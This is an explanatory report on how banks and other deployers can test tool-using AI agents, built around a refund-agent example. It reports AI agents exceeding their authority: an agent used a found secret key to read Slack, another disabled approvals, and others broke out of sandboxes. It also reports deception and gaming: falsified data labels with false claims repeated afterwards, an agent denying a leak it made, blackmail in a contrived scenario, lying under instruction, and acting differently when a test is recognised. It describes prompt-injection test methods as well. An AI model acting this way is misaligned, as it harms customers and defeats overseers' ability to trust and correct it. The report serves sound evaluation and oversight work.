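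In a joint test, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea left irrelevant and sensitive material in the systems their agents used, as a real company would (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). If a tester supplies only the records a task requires, she can't find out whether the agent would access records it doesn't need.

The model playing the customer can spoil a test. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported it couldn't find the reservation, and the customer model invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price. In about 5% of runs in Singapore's setup, the customer model began to act as the assistant. Baek and colleagues reduced such problems by giving the customer model more details about the scenario and telling it to stay within them.

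Agents also noticed, though rarely, that they were in a test. This happened only in the flight-booking task, but it changed what the agent did. When a website wouldn't open, one agent reasoned that it was in a demonstration and made up a reservation. A test with obviously fake names and broken pages may therefore measure how the agent behaves in demonstrations rather than in real use.

Faults in the test environment can make an agent look worse than it is. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute of work by several countries, reports that agents ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. Leaving out unfinished runs can make an agent look better. Singapore's institute stopped any run that reached 60 steps and excluded it from the scores. One model fully succeeded in 20 of the 55 scored runs on the Korean tasks, or 36%,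 but its rate across all 60 runs would have been 33%. A bank testing an agent that handles refunds should count unfinished runs as failures, because a customer whose case is never completed doesn't get a refund.

### Scoring by another model

A trace can run to dozens of steps, so companies increasingly have another language model, called a judge, score it. The tester gives the judge the trace and a list of questions to answer about it. Ordinary software can answer some questions more reliably, such as whether the agent called the payment tool. A judge is more useful for deciding whether a message revealed something it shouldn't have.

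The judge has to examine what the agent did, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In one of the Singaporean and Korean tests, a customer asked an online shop to refund a faulty headset. Her record contained internal risk flags, so the shop's policy required the agent to refer her to a supervisor without telling her why. The agent noted this rule several times, but then sent her a message listing her risk level, her place on a watchlist and staff concerns about her past refunds. It reported afterwards that it had revealed none of this.

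How often judges agree with people varies widely. Baek and colleagues had people check a tenth of the runs, and they agreed with the judges on 99.3% of individual questions in Singapore's setup and 95.6% in Korea's. They agreed on 91.7% of whole runs in Singapore's setup. UK AISI reports that in the earlier multi-country exercise, two judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

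The difference in questions probably explains much of this gap. The newer test asked about single facts, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password that software uses), whereas the earlier judges had to decide whether a whole run was safe. The judge models also differed. The earlier figures may even be too favourable to the judges. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the people checking the judges could see their verdicts, and some may have accepted a verdict they would not have reached alone.

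Overall agreement is also a poor measure when failures are rare. Suppose people find a serious failure in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and the judge passes all 1,000. The judge agrees with them on 98% of the runs but misses all 20 failures. A reviewer should ask a vendor what share of the failures people found were caught by the judge, and how many good runs it failed.

### What recent tests found

The Singaporean and Korean institutes wrote six tasks each, covering work such as refunds, delivery queries, staff onboarding and software maintenance. None of the tasks involved an attacker. Each institute built its own setup and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three large models, which they did not name, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled the data properly.

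| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's setup | Singapore's tasks, Korea's setup | Korea's tasks, Singapore's setup | Korea's tasks, Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These scores are low partly because a run had to meet every requirement of its task, and each task had between 5 and 15. The agents met between 74% and 94% of the correctness requirements and at least 80% of the data requirements. But an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time.

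In the refund task, a company that measured only task completion would have missed how often the models mishandled data. The simulated customer kept asking for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Korea's setup, models A and C met most of the correctness requirements but handled the data properly in no more than 20% of runs. In Singapore's setup, both models answered every delivery query correctly but mishandled data every time.

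Some failures were ordinary tool errors. Agents that had to email a new employee sometimes guessed the address instead of looking it up, and came up with three different wrong addresses. The refund agent could make the same kind of error by guessing an account number.

Model B scored 58.3% on Singapore's tasks in one setup and 35.0% in the other, though both institutes had agreed on the tasks and the scoring. A bank therefore can't use a vendor's score as a substitute for testing the agent in its own systems. It also can't look up the model it rents, because the results don't name the models.

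The multi-country exercise was larger and tested different situations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates its results to July 2025. Two models attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful; in others, a file contained a hidden instruction; in the rest, an innocent request was ambiguous or risky. UK AISI reports that agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English cases. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise where models only held conversations, the best scores were about 99%.

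To expose basic problems, the organisers chose risky cases and gave the agents few safeguards, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would fail an ordinary customer. The organisers also cared more about improving test methods than about the scores, and newer models may do better. But the drop from 99% is a good reason not to rely on a model's chatbot safety tests when giving it tools.

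Companies can also design tests around one specific worry. City Developments, a Singaporean property company, feared that its internal agent would show employees information they were not allowed to see. The consultancy Knovel tested the agent with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, and compared the answers with those authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. IMDA describes the method but not the results.

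### Testing for prompt injection

Testers check for prompt injection by hiding an instruction in something the agent has to read. For example, a customer's message to the refund agent might include a fake note from the bank with an instruction to send the money to another account. Seah and colleagues built cases of this kind from public collections, including 25 tasks from InjecAgent and 13 from AgentDojo. The agent failed if it carried out any part of the hidden instruction. It also failed if it refused the user's legitimate request, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious isn't much use.

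Reviewers usually want the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does at least part of what the attacker wanted. Subtracting the exercise's pass rate from 100% doesn't give this figure, because some failures were refusals and the headline pass rates combine hidden instructions with other risks. The 40% pass rate therefore doesn't show that 60% of injections succeed.

In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, Google and several Singaporean agencies built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. The agent followed some of these instructions and went to web addresses it had no reason to visit. IMDA, which took part, doesn't say how often this happened, but suggests a list of permitted websites as one remedy.

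Even a low success rate is a risk, because attackers can try again. If an injection works 1% of the time and a fraudster sends it 100 times, the chance that it works at least once is about 63%. He can then reuse the version that worked. Real attackers also rewrite failed attacks, which a test with fixed messages doesn't replicate. A reviewer should therefore treat the measured rate as a minimum and ask how much money the agent could send if an attack succeeded. The bank's limits on each customer and on the daily total would matter more here than reducing the rate from 2% to 1%.

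### Success on repeated trials

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95 to the power 8) of succeeding in all of eight independent trials. Testers sometimes write this measure as pass^8. Vendors may instead quote the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which for the same agent is practically 100%. That figure is useful for a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but not for a customer seeking a refund, who gets only one attempt.

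Running each case several times also shows whether an agent fails at random or only on certain types of case. Two refund agents might both succeed in 95% of runs. The first has a 5% chance of failing on each run of any case. The second always fails on foreign-currency fees, which make up 5% of cases, and never fails on anything else. If a tester runs every case eight times, the first agent gets about 66% of them right all eight times and the second gets 95%. The second agent is much easier to make safe, because the bank can send foreign-currency cases to staff.

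IMDA recommends repeated runs, including runs with small changes to the input. Ten runs of a case, as in the Singaporean and Korean test, are enough to catch an agent that fails often, but can miss one that fails occasionally. Model B completed one onboarding task perfectly in all ten runs in each setup, but based on ten runs alone, its true failure rate for that task could plausibly be as high as 26%.

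### Bounds on rare failures

That 26% comes from a formula that applies to any set of independent tests with no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the clean result. For more than about 30 tests, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

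If the bank runs 1,000 tests and the refund agent never sends money to a stranger's account, the upper bound on the rate of such payments is about 0.3%. At 50,000 cases a month, that would mean up to 150 such payments a month on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show that.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 50,000 cases |
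|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 5 |

To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than 5 times a month on average, the bank needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 5 a month, the bank would get through 30,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% chance that the agent is safe.

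A bank could run 30,000 tests in a few days, because many can run at once. In the Singaporean and Korean test, Singapore's tasks took between 45 seconds and six minutes on average. Checking the results would take much longer. At three minutes each, it would take about ten employees a month. A judge model would reduce this work, but if it wrongly failed 1% of good runs, staff would still have to examine 300 false alarms.

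The bank can avoid much of this testing by building its most important limits into ordinary software. If the payment tool rejects anything above £200, a tester can check the limit directly with £200.00, £200.01 and two payments of £175, instead of having to show that the model never attempts a larger refund. If the tool sends money only to the account the bank charged, she can test that in the same way. She then needs repeated trials only for decisions that no fixed rule can make, such as whether a customer's complaint is valid.

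### How real use breaks the assumptions

The calculation is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will handle. They seldom are, because testers write cases for the problems they can imagine. A bank might instead use last year's refund requests, which is better, but a new fee or a payment outage can suddenly change what customers write about.

It also assumes that the tests are independent. A team might produce 30,000 cases by having a model reword 300 originals. If the agent's failures depend on the underlying situation and not the wording, the bank has in effect run about 300 tests. The upper bound is then 1%, or 500 failures a month, which is a hundred times the bound the bank calculated from 30,000 cases.

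A third assumption is that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer is a judge model that misses one failure in five, a clean result on 1,000 tests allows about 187 failures a month instead of 150. Rare failures may be harder to recognise than common ones, so the judge could miss more than that.

The test results also apply only as long as the agent stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model the week after testing, the 30,000 results describe a product the bank no longer uses. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the events that should trigger a review. Small changes to the instructions can get a lighter review. The bank will need a shorter set of tests to repeat after every update, and enough notice from the vendor to run them.

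Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that testing before launch can't fully anticipate changes in data, users adapting to the system, or delays in learning the correct answer. They also point out that "safety" often has no agreed definition precise enough to measure. The paper proposes a way of thinking about audits and reports no new tests of agents. The definition problem applies directly to the bank, because someone has to decide what makes a refusal unfair before testers can count unfair refusals. The other problems are reasons to keep measuring after launch.

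### What the FCA has seen firms do

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published observations on good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. They draw on the regulator's supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms try out systems with its support. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the FCA will update them as the technology changes.

According to National Law Review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. The FCA expects firms to test outcomes for different kinds of customers. Some firms had assumed that their AI's writing was clear without checking whether different groups understood it. One firm did better by first showing its new complaint replies to a sample of customers, who found them clearer.

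Lewis Silkin reports a warning against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable customers without proper tests. For the refund agent, the bank could write cases in which a customer mentions a bereavement or says she can't afford food, and measure how often the agent passes her to a person. The Paypers (2026) describes another firm that kept an up-to-date list of such signals for its chatbot. The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their systems and keep an alternative ready. The bank might send the agent ten times the usual number of cases at once, or cut off the account database halfway through a refund.

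A few firms are testing with the regulator's help. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced that eight more, including Barclays and UBS, would join its AI Live Testing programme. Advai, a London company, provides the programme's technical support. The firms' tests include agentic payments. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, which may provide the first figures from British firms on agents that handle money.

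### Choosing a pass mark

Neither regulator's guidance sets a passing score. IMDA's advice on testing contains no number, and each organisation must decide for itself whether the remaining risk is "tolerable". Accounts of the FCA's observations don't mention a minimum score either. The FCA considers it good practice for a firm to set a clear risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it will accept) and use it to guide where it deploys AI. Mondaq expects the FCA to demand more as firms give AI greater autonomy. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify that level. Providers must state the system's accuracy in their instructions.

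Letting each firm set its own pass mark makes sense, because no single percentage could suit both an agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays refunds. But a firm could then choose a mark that its agent has already reached. The obvious safeguard is to write down the pass mark, and who approved it, before running the tests.

Published examples give little help with choosing a passing threshold. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The system ends a run if the agent doesn't reach a passing threshold on two automatic checks within three attempts. IMDA describes the system but doesn't say what the threshold is or how the company chose it.

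A firm can set its error limit from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose the bank can bear £10,000 a month in mistaken refunds, and a mistaken refund averages £40. The bank can then accept 250 mistaken refunds a month, or 0.5% of cases. It should compare this limit with the upper bound on the error rate rather than the observed rate. With 1,000 tests, one mistaken refund gives an upper bound of about 0.47%, which passes. Two give about 0.63%, which fails, even though the observed rate is only 0.2%.

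Other types of failure need their own pass marks. The bank might accept no more than 5 cases a month in which the agent reveals another customer's data. Meeting that limit requires either 30,000 tests without a leak or a design that never gives the agent such data. If the bank averaged all the results into one score, good results on simple refunds could hide a serious leak.

Many firms will want to compare the agent with their staff. This is reasonable up to a point, since staff make mistakes too, and insisting on a perfect agent could leave customers with worse service. But few firms know their employees' error rate. For a fair comparison, a firm would have to give staff and the agent the same cases and score them the same way. If staff are wrong 2% of the time and the agent 1%, the firm would need to test each on about 2,300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

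An agent that makes errors at the same rate as human employees can still do more harm. Employees make different mistakes on different days, and colleagues may notice some of them. An agent can repeat one mistake for every customer in the same situation, and a fraudster who discovers it can exploit it thousands of times.

The average can also hide which customers the errors affect. Suppose staff are wrong 2% of the time for all customers, while the agent is wrong 5% of the time for the tenth of customers who write in poor English and 0.5% of the time for the rest. The agent's overall error rate is 0.95%, less than half that of staff. Yet it would make about 250 mistakes a month among those 5,000 customers, while staff would make 100.

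## What evidence of misalignment tells a reviewer

Tests can show how often the refund agent breaks a rule, but usually not why. Suppose the bank hasn't yet built its £200 monthly limit into the payment tool, and the agent pays a customer £350 as two refunds of £175 when it should have passed her case to staff. The agent may have made an error, such as reading the limit as applying to each payment. Someone may have attacked it with a message containing a hidden instruction to split the refund. Or it may have understood the limit and bypassed it to close the case. This last explanation would be misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developer or user intended, including by exceeding its authority or deceiving them.

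The payment is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

| Cause | What the bank would change | What would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Clearer instructions and tool descriptions, more tests of similar cases | Filtering customers' messages |
| Attack | What the agent reads, and whether the part that reads messages can also pay | Explaining the limit more clearly |
| Misalignment | The model or its version, the targets it works under, how closely software watches it | Repeating a rule the agent already understood |

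A limit in the payment tool stops the payment whatever caused the agent to attempt it, so the bank should build the limit before it investigates the cause. But a payment tool can't make the agent report its work honestly or refuse customers fairly, and the cause matters more when the agent breaks rules like these.

### Why a trace often can't settle the cause

Attacks are the easiest cause to identify, because the trace should contain the attacker's instruction. Error and misalignment are much harder to tell apart. In the headset test, the agent revealed a customer's risk flags and then denied having done so. It may have been deceiving its user, but an agent that had lost track of its own message would leave the same trace.

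Developers, too, find some honest mistakes hard to distinguish from strategic misbehaviour by looking at actions alone, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. The model's written reasoning can help, though it may be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic can also examine the calculations inside its models, which a bank that rents a model can't do. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes reckless actions taken to achieve a user's goal, with internal signs that the model recognised them as transgressive.

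The bank can rerun the case with one thing changed. If the agent stops splitting refunds when the instructions specify that £200 is a monthly total, the cause was probably error. If it stops only when the tester deletes a sentence from the customer's message, the bank should suspect an attack. If it restates the monthly limit correctly and still splits the refund, misalignment becomes more likely, especially if it does so more often when its instructions set a target for closing cases. The tester would need to run each version perhaps 50 times.

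In OpenAI's tests, the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of runs in one set of office tasks. When testers gave the model a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been that the model failed to recognise when it needed approval, or acted as if it already had it.

This is typical of the misalignment that developers report from ordinary work. OpenAI attributes such misalignment in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. A compliance team would also worry about a well-meaning employee with these habits.

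### What developers and institutes count

Most published figures come from system cards, the reports on capabilities, safety tests and known failures that developers publish with a model. The table uses OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Results for their successor come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

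| What testers counted | Setting | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions the user hadn't authorised (OpenAI) | Simulated office applications with ambiguous instructions | Percentages only | GPT-6 Astra: 6.8%, or 4.3% with a policy on when to ask |
| Attempts to get round a warning or refusal (OpenAI) | Mostly low-stakes office tasks | Percentages only | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Actions a reasonable user would strongly object to (OpenAI) | Past coding tasks, replayed with simulated tools | 54,218 | GPT-6 Astra: 34 runs (0.063%) |
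| Use of files or credentials outside a sealed test area (Help Net Security) | Deliberately weakened barriers, with most tasks impossible otherwise | Over 1,800 scenarios | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research, in OpenAI's card) | Simulated research on the welfare of AI models | 10,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 17 runs (0.17%) |
| Workarounds of safety filters or permission checks (Anthropic) | Monitored use inside Anthropic | Share of all monitored outputs | Mythos 5.1: under 0.01% |

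The results range from under 0.01% to 19%, mostly because the testers counted different things in different settings. They don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer.

The test of unauthorised transactions is the closest to the refund agent's work. OpenAI put the model in simulated email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks awkward, with similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The approval policy helped Astra less than it had helped Sol, and Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). A bank should therefore not assume that a good approval policy also protects its records.

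The replayed coding tasks are more realistic. OpenAI took conversations between its staff and Codex, its coding agent, and removed the agent's last turn. Astra then took that turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor rated Astra's actions from 0 to 4. One of the 34 runs at level 3 began with a request to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without authorization. In another of these runs, an employee asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its actions.

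Sol had 73 runs at level 3, so Astra's rate was less than half of Sol's. But the monitor also gave Astra a lower rating of 1 or 2, for things such as overstating its confidence, in 13.62% of tasks. A vendor can therefore truthfully report Astra's misalignment rate on the same set of tasks as either 0.063% or almost 14%, depending on whether it counts the lower ratings.

Evidence from real use is rarer. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 overstating what a user had authorised to get past a check. Each time, the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company reports minimal real-world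 impact. The UK's AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that Astra sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in simulated cybersecurity tests.

Results on misuse often appear near these figures, and reviewers should keep the two separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. In this kind of failure, a user asks for something harmful and the model complies. For the refund agent, it matters mainly if staff or customers make such requests.

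### Deception and gaming the test

In one of its deception tests, OpenAI gives a model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final answer doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. The bank could run a similar test in an afternoon by disconnecting the account database and checking whether the refund agent tells the customer that it can't see their account.

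Apollo tested for falsified work. Astra labelled data for a simulated study, and in 17 of 10,000 runs it entered labels it should have known were false. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra entered no false labels in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, though, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. This is worse for a reviewer than the original false label because it also undermines the investigation.

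Pressure can come from instructions too. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows a company's instruction to lie. For example, it might comply if a bank told it to say, falsely, that refunds "always take 14 days". It is also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, which a fraudster might well exploit.

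A model can also game a test by working out how testers will score it and acting on that. To look for this, OpenAI has another model read the written reasoning, and counts a run as "oversight gaming" if the tested model's behaviour seems to follow from thoughts about its graders in a way that undermines the result. A run can look safe and still count. For example, a refund agent might pass a large refund request to staff because it has worked out that a tester planted the case. The score would be correct, but it would give little evidence of what the agent does with a real customer.

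### Harmful choices under pressure

The best-known experiments put models in situations where doing harm would serve their goal. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

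The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and that they knew of no such case in real use. The scenario put the compromising fact in plain view and left the model few other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that models of that time could choose serious harm without an attacker or an obvious mistake, but it doesn't give a rate that a bank could apply to its own agents.

Later work has been more useful to deployers. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, ran the same scenario 66,600 times with ten models and tested controls that companies already use for employees. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the agent could refer its problem to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. An equivalent control would let the refund agent easily hand over a case it can't resolve without the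 handover causing it to miss a target.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this test. That is good news, but the scenario had been public for months, and Anthropic noted that training on situations close to a test can lower the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. A vendor that quotes a zero on this test in 2026 therefore gives a reviewer very little evidence of how its model behaves in other situations.

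Business targets are a more ordinary source of pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) describes 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent could reach a performance target by breaking a rule. Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to achieve the result and one that only gave it an incentive. The 12 models tested broke the rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. The lowest rate is one violation in 80 cases, so that model's true rate could be several times higher.

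The bank could base a good test on this benchmark. If a manager tells the refund agent to close 95% of cases within a day, a tester can run the same 100 difficult cases with and without that instruction and compare how often the agent splits refunds, refuses valid claims or marks unfinished cases as closed. The target, which the bank can remove, may do more damage than any property of the model.

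### Do compliance reviews use these figures?

Regulators rarely seem to ask for misalignment rates. IMDA, FINRA and the FCA don't ask a deployer to obtain one from a system card, and they don't set a maximum rate for agents. Regulators do ask about the behaviour behind the figures, but they use other terms. IMDA refers to unauthorised actions, and FINRA refers to agents that exceed their authority.

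Vendor questionnaires and certification criteria mostly cover whether a control exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a long questionnaire of this kind for AI suppliers, and a supplier can complete such a form without giving any failure rate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not direct evidence of how a model behaves. AIUC-1, a newer private standard for agents, comes closer to providing such evidence because it calls for outside testing of whether an agent's tool calls exceed their intended scope. This tests the finished agent and doesn't rely on the model developer's figures.

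Insurers have also avoided the question of cause. In 2025 the insurance start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than customers expected from an initial assessment. In the United States, standard wording available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Under either type of policy, an insurer could resolve a claim over the two £175 refunds without anyone deciding whether the agent had erred or misbehaved.

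Vendors often have no such figures to give reviewers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined what the makers of 30 prominent agents had published. Only four agents had their own system card, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information on third-party testing. Most were built on models from a few developers, so a vendor may refer a reviewer to the model's card. But that card describes the model before the vendor added its own instructions and tools.

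Compliance teams can reasonably put their own tests ahead of a developer's figures. Ignoring the figures entirely is harder to defend, because the cards describe specific failures that a team might not think to test for. For example, Astra took a key from a running service. A reviewer who reads about this can check in a few minutes whether the bank's agent could reach any credentials it wasn't given.

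### What model developers must pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations and to meet the companies' own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration, size and architecture, and training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

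Annex XII doesn't mention results of alignment tests. A vendor could argue that a tendency to exceed authority is a "limitation" it needs to know about. That argument seems good, but the text doesn't specify how much detail the developer owes. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models, which may pose "systemic" risks, to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. These developers document the results for the Commission's AI Office but have no general duty to send them to customers.

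Article 53 also gives the right to documentation only to companies that build AI systems with the model. The bank has that right if it develops the refund agent itself on a rented model. If it buys a finished agent, the right belongs to the vendor, and the bank has to ask the vendor for the documentation. When the agent isn't high-risk, these articles don't require the vendor to answer. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to pass on what it receives, along with any results for the finished agent.

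### From a published rate to the bank's agent

If the vendor confirms that the refund agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, a reviewer shouldn't use either of two rates in OpenAI's card for that model to forecast the agent's unauthorised payments. At the card's rate of unauthorised transactions, 4.3% with an approval policy, the bank's 50,000 monthly cases would produce 2,150 such payments a month. At its rate of serious flags from the replayed coding tasks, they would produce about 31. The first estimate is almost 70 times the second.

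The main problem is that the bank's cases resemble neither set of tasks. OpenAI designed the office tasks to provoke failures, so 2,150 is far too high for a month of mostly simple refunds. The coding tasks came from real work, but programmers rarely ask an agent to send money, and few of them are trying to cheat it.

Tools and instructions change the result too. OpenAI tested this by running Astra in "dots", agents that run continuously and handle one job after another. The overall rate of severe misalignment was about the same as in Codex. But the agent moderately exceeded the scope of a task in 8.6% of runs when testers put five other tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% when they put ten. For instance, it might carry information from one task into an unrelated one. The bank could avoid much of this by starting the refund agent afresh for each customer, which it should probably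 do anyway to protect customers' data.

Safeguards usually make the bank's risk lower than the test results suggest, because both developers ran many of their tests without the filters and monitors they use in production, and the bank adds its own limits. These safeguards may still not cover the bank's particular risk. For example, OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools for misalignment, but its monitor doesn't have the bank's refund policy, so it may miss refunds that break the policy.

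A published rate also goes out of date quickly. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic released the three models between June and November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. A bank that spent three months on its review could have approved an agent based on evidence about a model its vendor no longer used.

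Newer models aren't better in every respect. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though most other flags became rarer, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Updating a test can also change a model's score. When OpenAI updated its test of whether models respect a blocked command, the failure rate for Sol, which was included only for comparison, rose from 5% to 7.3%. Reviewers should compare two models only on the same version of a test.

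Summary risk ratings are easy to misread. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low", and it raised its rating from "very low" in August because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Both ratings concern catastrophic harm, so a bank can't use them to judge whether the model will split refunds.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which affects every figure in the system cards. The agents in the Singaporean and Korean test rarely noticed, but Astra often did. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment, both because of this and because Apollo had only three days.

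Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. A measured failure rate of 1% would then mean a rate of 2% in the tests it did not recognise. If it recognised 95% of the tests, the same 1% would mean 20%. Testers could easily correct for this if they knew how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour then changes, but they seldom know either, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

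The best-known estimate of the difference comes from the blackmail experiment. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and Opus 4 is now an old model.

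The evidence for newer models is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. The company's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed those choices. The objection is fair, since a reader can't correct a rate without that estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

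Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than their individual flag rates. When OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Making the bank's own tests more realistic helps, but a model may still recognize them as tests. OpenAI replayed tasks taken from real work, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

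### GPT-6.1 Astra

Misalignment tests have stopped at least one release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI could act on such results because its tests could block a model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, models of that class must pass an alignment evaluation before wider use, even inside the company. OpenAI also had the new model, the older one to compare it with, and the authority to delay wider use.

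No deployer could have made this decision. A bank planning to move its refund agent to GPT-6.1 had no system card for that model. The GPT-6 Astra card, published 25 days before the report, described a model that stayed within its authority better than its predecessor, so a reviewer who extended that trend would have wrongly expected the next version to be better still.

The case is some evidence that developers take these measures seriously, at least when the results are bad enough. It doesn't show what rate OpenAI would have accepted, and a model that narrowly avoids being shelved may still be unsuitable for paying refunds. A bank could ask its vendor to report when a developer withdraws or delays a model over its behaviour.

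## Records, monitoring and incident reporting

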